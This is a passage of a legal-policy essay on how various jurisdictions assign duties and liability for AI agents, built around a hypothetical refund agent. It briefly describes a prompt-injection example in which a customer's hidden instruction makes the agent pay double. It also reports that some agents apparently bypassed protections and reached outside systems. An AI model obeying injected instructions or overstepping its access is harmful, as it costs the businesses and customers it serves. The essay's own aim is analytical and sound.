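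### The refund agent under three of these laws

The UK's rules on automated decisions, UNCITRAL's model law and China's Opinions would each draw the line for the refund agent in a different place. The UK row applies only if the decision is significant enough to trigger the safeguards.

| Test | Setting one: staff decide and pay | Setting two: staff click to approve | Setting three: the agent decides and pays |
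|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Outside the rule if staff really decide | Depends on whether the check is meaningful | Inside the rule |
| UNCITRAL: can act without necessary human review | The payment is a person's action, not the agent's | Arguable: the software could pay without the click | An automated system |
| China: who has authority over the decision | The user alone | The agent, with the user's authorisation | The agent alone, though the user keeps the final say |

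A refused kettle refund may be too small to count as significant in the UK, unless the refusal has a legal effect because the customer was entitled to the money. If the shop also sold heating systems and the agent refused a £3,000 refund, the shop would have to provide the four safeguards in setting three. Checking a sample of cases the next week would not change that, because no person took part in the decision. In setting two, whether the shop had to provide the safeguards would depend on whether the employee did more than click.

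The safeguards may also make better use of the shop's staff. If the agent decides alone and 20 customers a day ask for a person to look again, one employee can spend 24 minutes on each request, instead of 72 seconds on every claim. That is a considerable advantage, but human intervention on request doesn't help customers who accept a wrongful refusal because they don't know they can challenge it or don't think it's worth the trouble.

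Under UNCITRAL's model law, the classification matters much less to the customer. If the agent agrees to a refund, the shop cannot disown the agreement merely because nobody reviewed it. An optional article protects a business from some unexpected actions. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a claim and the agent agrees to pay double. The customer could not rely on that agreement if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A court might still ask whether the shop should have expected this kind of attack, called prompt injection, since it is well known.

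China's three classes match the shop's settings almost exactly, but they may not protect the customer. If the shop is the user, then the shop, not the customer, has the right to know and the final authority.

Under a separate passage of the Opinions, how heavily China would regulate the shop depends on where it uses an agent and what effects the agent could have, not on the three classes. In sensitive sectors, the authorities would decide which uses to permit and could require filings, tests and recalls, while lower-risk uses such as office work would rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. An agent in a sensitive sector could therefore face the stricter requirements even if a person approved every decision it made.

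## The case for rules based on the presence of AI

If legal duties depend on supervision, the shop can change its duties by changing one permission. Rules based on the presence of AI would remove that option. People who favour these rules argue that AI systems have faults that an employee cannot remove by approving the system's actions, and that developers have to look for those faults before anyone uses the system.

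### Faults that approval leaves in place

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it named the features of AI that create risk: "opacity, complexity, bias, a certain degree of unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour". Only the last of these has much to do with supervision. Zech (2023) quotes the list in *How Should We Regulate AI?* and suggests that current AI is both powerful and risky because it is trained rather than programmed. If a programmer had written the shop's refund rules, someone could find the line of code that led to the kettle refund being refused. A trained model has no such line for the employee who approves its decisions to check.

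Bias is hard to detect by reviewing decisions one at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after discovering it ranked candidates lower if their CVs mentioned women's activities. The tool had learned this pattern from past hiring data. A manager who approved its choices individually could have found each one reasonable.

The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the agent refuses 10% of claims written in perfect English and 15% of equally valid claims that contain spelling mistakes. If 100 of the day's 400 claims contain mistakes, about five extra customers a day lose their refunds, and each refusal comes with a plausible explanation. A developer can find the difference by testing thousands of matched claims, but an employee who has 72 seconds for each claim almost certainly can't.

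Errors also spread further when many businesses use the same model. Suppose 1,000 shops each use it to handle 400 claims a day, and it makes the same mistake in one claim in a thousand. It would make 400 mistakes a day across all the shops, but each shop would see only two or three a week, too few to suggest a common cause.

Human clerks are biased too, and nobody can inspect their minds either. But different clerks tend to make different mistakes, while a fault in a shared model affects every shop at once. The argument is weaker for simple AI models whose workings an expert can read. Approval also stops some individual errors, although it would take experiments to find out how many.

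### Who can fix a fault, and when

By the time the shop chooses a setting, the developer has selected the training data, tested the agent and sold it. If a duty to test for bias applied only in setting three, the developer would not know whether it had to run the tests. The shop might also start in setting one and switch a month later, when it would be too late to choose different training data. The AI Act avoids this problem by requiring the "provider", its term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, to assess the system's intended use beforehand. According to a summary on Mondaq, a system can be high-risk under the Act before anyone has used it.

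The shop may also be unable to repair a fault, or may not even know about it. According to Reed and colleagues, suppliers often don't disclose the risks they know about, probably for commercial reasons, and some don't realise that they have created a risk. Other faults appear only when components from several suppliers work together. Zech concludes that control has shifted from users to providers, and that the Act rightly gives providers most of the duties.

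This is a strong argument for putting duties on developers, but it has two limits. First, a model's developer may be no better able than the shop to find a fault that appears only when components are combined. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that model developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular agent with its own tools and surroundings, so someone closer to the shop has to test the agent as well. Second, a business that buys faulty accounting software is equally helpless, even if the software contains no AI. To justify special rules for AI, the argument must be combined with the point about opacity, since experts can read ordinary code but cannot yet read a large model in the same way.

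*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, strengthened the duty to share information. Under the amended Act, a business that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A business that ignores that instruction takes on a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

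### How the EU's AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It covers AI systems, and most of its duties apply only to those that are high-risk.

Under the Act, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Even in setting one, the refund agent has some independence because it chooses its own lookups, so it is an AI system in all three settings.

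*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission has since confirmed that the existing definitions bring agents within the Act. The Commission's reading seems right, because the definition includes decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments", and issuing a refund is such a decision. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that assess AI systems, and does not define it.

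Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated products, or are themselves such products, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers systems intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which span eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

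Human approval does not change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, set out how the Commission interprets Article 6. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) stresses that the guidelines contain no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's reason is that involving a person cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use.

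The Act instead makes supervision a duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A company cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer, because the rules themselves require supervision.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap in the Act's oversight rules. The company using the system must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it, but the Act does not clearly require the company to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designed. A business could buy an agent with an excellent review screen and let its staff ignore most of what the screen shows.

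### The exemption for supporting tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the Annex III areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
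- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically.

This gives human judgement a limited role in the test again. The result depends on how much of the decision the system is meant to shape, so a system that ranks job applicants does not escape the high-risk class merely because a manager reads the ranking. Splitting the work among several agents would not necessarily avoid that classification either. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines let a component stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

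Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. This is cheaper than requiring approval in advance, but providers have an incentive to describe their systems' work as preparatory.

The table shows how the rules would apply if the shop gave its agent other jobs. It draws partly on *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which matches common types of agent to the laws that cover them. The row on filing applications relies on an interpretation of Article 6(3) that a regulator might dispute.

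| Job | Status under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding refund claims | Not high-risk, though transparency duties apply | Refunds are outside the listed areas |
| Filing job applications by vacancy | Probably exempt | Hiring is a listed area, but this is a narrow procedural task |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | The ranking influences who gets the job |
| Deciding who may pay in instalments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness | Credit assessment is a listed use |

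These answers are the same whether staff make the decision, click to approve it or check a sample later. The Act therefore attaches lighter duties to an agent that pays refunds unsupervised than to one that ranks job applicants for a manager to interview. Someone who worries mainly about autonomy will find that odd, but the Act's defenders can reply that losing a job matters more than losing a small refund.

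None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin in 2026 and 2027, but the amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Developers update agents constantly, so there may be many disputes about whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change. The delay also means nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules work in practice.

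### Where agents strain the Act

The Act assumes that people can tell where a system begins and ends, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these assumptions may work for conventional AI but can easily fail for agents. They conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones, and that an agent may become more dangerous without adding to its provider's duties.

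This could happen if the shop buys an ordinary office agent to summarise documents and, a few months later, a manager connects it to the applicant records and asks it to rank candidates. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* uses much the same example to show that a new job can change an agent's classification. The model may be the same, but its use is now high-risk. The shop may also have become a provider, since Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way an organisation can take on that role.

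The draft guidelines partly address this problem. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This gives sellers of general agents a reason to restrict what customers can do with them, although the manager with the applicant records may never read the restrictions.

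Classification can be difficult even when the use is known. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators settled the Act's final text, so the share may be lower now. But it is still unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under education and vocational training.

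Another gap in the Act concerns the companies that supply an agent's tools. A browser or payment service can determine how much damage an agent does, yet its supplier may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on written agreements between the system provider and these suppliers. That may work for a large provider, but a small one will have little power to demand special terms from a payment service.

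Nannini and colleagues consider the Act from the position of a company that must comply with it. They argue that an agent's duties depend mainly on where it works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects, because most agents have similar internal designs. They advise providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also want access limits enforced outside the model, where a prompt injection cannot override them.

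Nannini and colleagues use "behavioural drift" to mean changes in an agent's behaviour as it runs. Their strictest conclusion is that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act. For example, a hiring agent might note that several people from one college did well and start ranking other graduates of that college higher. If the provider cannot trace such changes, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements it met when it went on sale. On this view, the agent would not comply even if a manager reviewed every ranking.

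This supports the claim that some AI faults need attention however closely people supervise. It gives less support to applying rules merely because a product contains AI. In the first step that Nannini and colleagues recommend, a provider learns a great deal from knowing what its product can do and to whom, but almost nothing from knowing that it contains AI.

### Thresholds for the largest models

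A purer version of the AI-based approach regulates models before anyone has chosen a use for them. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model and the agent therefore fall under different sets of rules. The model's provider must give businesses that build on it the information they need to comply with the Act, even if the agent is not high-risk.

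Further duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. A model usually falls under these duties if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold that Osogami criticises. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. Developers must notify the EU's AI Office when they expect to cross the threshold. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate the total while planning a training run, when nobody can yet measure how closely future customers will supervise their agents.

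A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and described in detail by Gardhouse and colleagues, explains how to meet the duties. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also test how a model behaves with tools and over a series of actions, and hold it back if the risks are unacceptable. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

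Computation is only a rough guide to danger. It ignores the work an agent does while running, as Osogami objects, and doesn't account for which tools the agent can use. The threshold could therefore miss a model that runs a harmful agent and catch one used only to approve routine refunds. These are good reasons not to treat the threshold as a measure of risk, but they matter less if it is only used to select models for closer examination, particularly since the Commission can also designate a model below it.

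The threshold also does little about bias, one of the main reasons for regulating AI. Bias is not among the code's four mandatory risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that studies have found biased results from models well behind the most advanced ones, including in CV screening. Rules for the largest models can therefore supplement but not replace rules on hiring systems.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that recent laws in California and New York focus instead on the characteristics of the developer and apply their heavier duties to large developers. This avoids having to classify each system by its intended use, but it may miss a highly capable agent from a small company.

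### Whether "AI" is too vague

Critics of AI-based rules say that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. Zech, who broadly supports the Act's approach, takes this objection seriously. He recalls that the Act first covered almost any automated decision-making and lawmakers then restricted it to autonomous systems, which raised the problem of defining autonomy. He thinks machine learning is a clear enough concept but is unsure whether it can support a legal rule. He also expects AI to spread through society as computers did, and notes that no single law covers everything computers do. He suggests that rules for particular sectors may be part of the answer.

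Recital 12 partly addresses this by excluding systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" and making the ability to infer the main feature of AI. The Act therefore covers the chatbot and the refund agent but not the thermostat or the scheduled payment script. This division is more useful than the oldest textbook definition of an agent, which includes even the thermostat.

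Some cases are still borderline, because the recital also covers systems that infer from "encoded knowledge", which doesn't require training. Suppose staff write the returns policy as 200 rules and a program combines them to decide each claim. One lawyer could argue that the program isn't AI because people defined all the rules, and another that it is AI because it infers its answer from encoded knowledge.

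The broad definition covers harmless software without greatly burdening it, because most AI systems don't carry heavy duties. A spam filter that learns from old emails, for example, is an AI system, but filtering spam is not a high-risk use. The company running it has a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendment softened that duty so that it requires no particular level of knowledge.

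In the 2026 amendment, legislators acknowledged that the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk class beyond what was justified. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators thereby conceded part of the objection, but the change also shows that they can narrow a category without abandoning rules about AI.

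The harder problem is that the definition leaves out systems that treat people the same way without using AI. Suppose one employer's hiring model has learned to reject people with gaps in their careers, and another employer has written the same rule by hand. Only the first uses AI, but both reject the same kind of applicant. The law can justifiably treat the two employers somewhat differently, because anyone who sees the handwritten rule can read it, while finding the learned one takes testing. That is a good reason to require tests and records for the model, but not to give the applicants it rejects a better claim to compensation.

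## The case for full responsibility whatever the supervision

People who start from the harm caused by a decision argue that responsibility for it should not depend on whether AI was involved or how closely people supervised it. They think an organisation should answer for whatever it uses, and that its duties should vary only with what the thing is used for and the damage that could follow.

The shop's customer has good reason to want such a rule. The shop refused her claim, and she can't tell whether an employee wrote the refusal, clicked to approve it or never saw it. The shop knows, because it chose the level of supervision, and it keeps whatever it saves on wages. If her rights depended on that level, she would have to find out how the shop handles claims before she knew whether she had a case against it.

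The CMA already takes this position on consumer law. Its guidance compares an agent to an employee and holds the business responsible even when another company designed or supplied the agent. It also suggests that the business discuss compliance with that company. But the guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It is one regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

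### The defence that California removed

California has put part of the principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, codified as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

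Legislators were acting early, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Its example of a company that had tried was Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

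British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made "no difference" whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. People often overstate the ruling by citing it as proof that companies are responsible for their AI whatever happens. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the ruling doesn't settle what a careful company would owe. It also came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

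AB 316 doesn't settle that question either. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The draft that the committee analysed in June 2025 did not spell this out. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even though it could bear on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text lets defendants raise all three, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

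Suppose a customer in California sues the shop over a wrongful refusal. The shop can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that the developer sold it a model that ignores seasonal exceptions, or that the shop tested the agent on a thousand claims and nobody could have predicted this mistake. This last argument is close to the one the law forbids. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the AI works.

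The effect of AB 316 will therefore depend on how broadly courts describe the mistake. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the agent would overlook this customer's December purchase, but anyone could foresee that an agent will sometimes misread a returns policy. Defendants will seldom escape liability if courts ask whether that general kind of mistake was foreseeable, but if courts ask about the specific mistake, defendants could in effect still use the defence that the law forbids. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability for agents' actions, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

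### What the UK regulators have said

UK regulators have mostly applied the laws they already enforce. On 8 October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it had made enquiries about tests and deployments of AI agents. It had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that acting autonomously "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

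This is a statement of policy, not a ruling. Neely (2026), a governance adviser, stresses in the commentary *AI agents* that the ICO has imposed no penalties and found nobody in breach. The ICO also admitted that current methods of training models make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on the same day, which will feed into a statutory code. Although the ICO is sure that somebody must comply, it is still asking who counts as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and so carries most of the legal duties. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists this question among the call's themes.

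On 30 October the ICO, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom, which work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), issued a statement on personal AI agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the four regulators will cooperate. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

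Holding organisations fully responsible for the AI agents they deploy protects a customer when a shop runs the agent, but it is much less clear what it does for her when she runs a personal agent herself. Suppose her agent sends back the wrong kettle. The shop did nothing wrong, and on UNCITRAL's approach the mistake would count as her own act. She might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but that would depend on her contract and on consumer law.

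The FCA went further in late November, reminding firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). But the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could themselves come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments easier or take investment decisions for consumers.

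This approach applies the rules to the makers of agents because of what their products do. If an agent arranges a loan, it has done so whether or not the customer clicks to approve it, and a regulator can establish that without assessing how closely anyone supervised the agent.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is an example of rules based on use. It covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not require AI, so if a computer applies a rule against career gaps, it counts whether a person wrote the rule or the system learned it from data.

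Most duties begin only when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, which is one about education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. A decision to refund a kettle doesn't qualify. If the shop used its agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would probably be making lending decisions.

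To "materially influence" a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor in it and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical and incidental uses don't count. An agent that recommends refusing a customer credit would normally meet both conditions in all three of the shop's settings, since a recommendation can shape the decision even when an employee makes it.

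The shop would have to tell customers in advance that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of refusing someone, it would have to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The customer could then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Meaningful human review has these conditions:

- the business has designated the reviewer, who has authority to approve, change or override the decision;
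- the reviewer has training for the task;
- the reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- the reviewer "does not default to the system output";
- the reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

An employee with 72 seconds and a summary written by the agent would almost certainly fail this test. More importantly, when an employee passes it, California's privacy rules can stop applying to the system altogether, because a properly informed human is making the decision. In Colorado, a customer can request meaningful review after a refusal, but a business gets no exemption for reviewing the decision beforehand.

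Even so, an exemption for spreadsheets depends on both supervision and AI. A spreadsheet is exempt only if it requires human analysis *and* does not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. A loan officer who reads incomes from an ordinary spreadsheet and then decides can rely on the exemption. It would not cover a spreadsheet whose formula refuses everyone below a certain income without human review, even though no AI is involved, or one containing a machine-learned credit score, however carefully the officer studies it.

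The exemption is a reasonable way to keep ordinary office work out of the law. It also shows how hard it is to write a rule based on use alone. To exempt a harmless tool, the drafters identified it by the two features they had left out of the general definition.

The bill places fewer duties on companies that make general-purpose systems. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give deployers documentation about uses, training data and known limitations, but only if it sold, configured or advertised the product for consequential decisions. If the shop decided on its own to use a general assistant to judge credit, the shop would have the duties and the assistant's developer might have none. The bill also doesn't settle who compensates the customer, because the attorney general enforces it and individuals cannot sue under it.

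### Responsibility without foresight

Holding an organisation responsible for whatever it deploys can conflict with the principle that responsibility follows control. Reed and colleagues don't think regulators can resolve this conflict by treating agents like staff. They argue that because an agent imitates reasoning about causes, it may mistake a correlation for a cause. The refund agent might refuse an honest claim because it was sent after midnight, when false claims are more common. A manager who has only supervised clerks might never think to test for this.

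Reed and colleagues also point out that regulators expect a firm to predict its risks, control them and explain what went wrong afterwards. A firm that cannot do these things can still write policies and appoint committees, but those policies may miss the actual danger. They conclude that basing firms' responsibility on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable.

The law firm Ashurst reports that an earlier paper from the four UK regulators, the DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, warned of "many hands", meaning that accountability can be split among the companies that supply an agent. Ashurst's own example is a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could involve all four regulators at once.

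Reed and colleagues would also keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They reject the usual justification for doing so. Another justification is that the shop chose to use an agent whose mistakes it could not foresee, and did so for its own benefit.

That is enough to justify making the shop pay back money it owed anyway. It is a weaker reason to punish the shop, particularly if the supplier knew about the fault and kept quiet. A fine implies that the business did something wrong, but a £40 refund doesn't. UK financial regulation already makes a similar distinction for individuals, since a senior manager is personally responsible for a firm's breach only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

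### Whether the maker should pay instead

If the shop knows so little about the agent, perhaps the agent's developer should pay. Interface proposes moving liability towards developers as agents need less supervision. The opposite worry is that people who supervise an agent only a little will bear too much of the blame.

Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system and the people behind it. The employee in setting two is in the same position, because the click proves that somebody approved the refusal, even though that person had little chance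 of noticing what was wrong with it.

In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), Tschider proposes that the law concentrate less on the human in the loop and more on the people who choose an AI product's data, then design, train and test it. She argues that contracts limiting liability can separate these people from the injury. On this view, the human in the loop can shield everyone earlier in the chain from responsibility.

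An American case shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not always protect the manufacturer from liability. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on SAE's scale, so McGee was supposed to watch the road.

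In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* still assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It set the victims' compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, and one jury's percentages don't bind other courts.

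The verdict counts against the view that a maker's liability should begin where supervision ends. The design made McGee fully responsible for watching the road, and the jury agreed that he was mostly to blame, but it also held Tesla liable for its design and warnings, which were the same whether or not he looked up. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent does wrong by hiding a known fault, even if the buyer reviews every decision. If the developer disclosed everything, it does not become careless because the buyer stops reviewing.

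So it seems better to hold makers responsible for what they did than to vary liability with the agent's autonomy. The customer can still claim from the shop, and the shop can then recover some or all of the money from the developer, but only if its contract allows this. A supplier's standard terms may limit what a small business that accepts them can recover, so a legislature that chose this arrangement might also have to restrict such terms.

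### Who pays for one wrong refusal

Suppose the kettle cost £40 and the agent refuses the refund because it overlooked the extended returns period. The shop promised that period in its terms, so it owes the £40 under the contract however closely people supervise the agent. The customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Other kinds of liability matter for any further loss. Suppose the customer was counting on the money and had to pay a £25 bank charge. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but assume for comparison that the law allows this one.

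Under fault liability, the customer has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In settings one and two, the careless party could be the employee who accepted a wrong draft, or the shop, which allowed 72 seconds for each claim. In setting three, she would have to show that the shop was careless in how it tested, limited or sampled the agent's work. If the shop did all of that well and the developer was also careful, she bears the £25 loss herself.

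Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee. The shop would pay for an employee's careless click even if it had trained its staff perfectly. In setting three there may be no careless employee, and the agent can't take the employee's place because it is not a legal person who can commit a wrong. In a January 2026 draft statement on liability for AI harms in English private law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, also takes the view that AI has no legal personality. A legislature could extend vicarious liability to agents by asking whether a clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless.

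Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so if the law placed it on deployers, the shop would pay in every setting. Placing it on developers through product liability would help this customer less, because she would have to show that the software was defective, and product liability mostly covers injury and property damage, not bank charges.

| Who pays the £25 | Setting one: staff decide and pay | Setting two: staff click to approve | Setting three: the agent decides and pays |
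|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The shop if it organised the work carelessly; the employee if the check was careless | The same, though a rushed click points more towards the shop | The shop if it tested or monitored carelessly; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Vicarious, existing rule | The shop, if the employee was careless | The shop, if the employee was careless | Nobody, unless an employee set up or monitored the agent carelessly |
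| Vicarious, extended to agents | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| Strict, on the deployer | The shop | The shop | The shop |

A careless developer might also owe a share under the fault rule. The row for the extended rule assumes a careful clerk would have noticed the extended period, which is likely because the shop had published it.

Under the existing rules, the customer may have the weakest claim in setting three, where supervision is lowest. An employee's mistake is fairly easy to show, but careless testing is hard for an outsider to prove. A shop could therefore reduce its liability by taking people out of the process, the opposite of what supporters of supervision want. Courts could prevent this by treating the lack of review as careless in itself, but then they would have to decide how much review is enough. Strict liability for deployers avoids this problem, which I think is the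 best argument for it.

### What compensation leaves out

Supporters of full responsibility also hope it will lead to the right amount of supervision. A shop that pays for every mistake can compare the cost of checking with the cost of errors, and it knows more about both than a legislature does. It might review large refunds closely and leave small ones to the agent.

But the shop pays only for mistakes that customers pursue. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten £40 refunds a day, and three of the customers complain and receive £65 each. The shop pays out £195, but it would have paid £400 if the agent had approved all ten. Before counting the cost of handling complaints and losing customers, the shop is £205 a day better off with the faulty agent, even though it fully compensates everyone who complains.

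Full responsibility for individual losses therefore needs to be backed by some duties that apply before a loss occurs, and these need not depend on how closely anyone supervises the agent. A rule for refunds similar to Colorado's requirement to explain a refusal could lead more people to challenge wrong decisions. The CMA can act without waiting for each customer to complain, and the threat of a fine gives the shop more reason to avoid wrong refusals.

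Advance rules matter even more when the damage could exceed what a business can pay. A firm with £100,000 in assets has little more to fear from a £10 million claim than from a £100,000 one, since either would ruin it. A legislature could require such a firm to carry insurance before using an agent for dangerous work, and the insurer would have its own reasons to ask how the firm tests and supervises the agent.

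## Whether less supervision means more risk

Duties that apply before anyone has lost money must be based on some measure of what could go wrong. People who want those duties to increase as supervision decreases assume that less supervised agents are more dangerous. This could mean that a particular agent, such as the shop's refund agent, becomes riskier when people stop checking it, or that agents working alone are generally riskier than agents with somebody watching. A law that sorted different agents by their supervision would have to assume the second claim. The first claim is fairly safe to make, but the second is much less certain.

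### Taking supervision away from one agent

Suppose the refund agent gets eight of its 400 daily claims (2%) wrong, and the employee in setting two catches half of those mistakes. If the shop moves to setting three, the number of mistakes that reach customers rises from four a day to eight. Checking makes no difference if the employee catches nothing, and it makes things worse if the employee often overrules correct decisions. But removing the checks increases the risk as long as they stop more mistakes than they cause.

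Another reason to expect this, according to Anthropic, is that agents have more room to misread what a user wants when they act with less human oversight. An employee who sees a draft refusal can notice that the customer asked for a replacement, not a refund.

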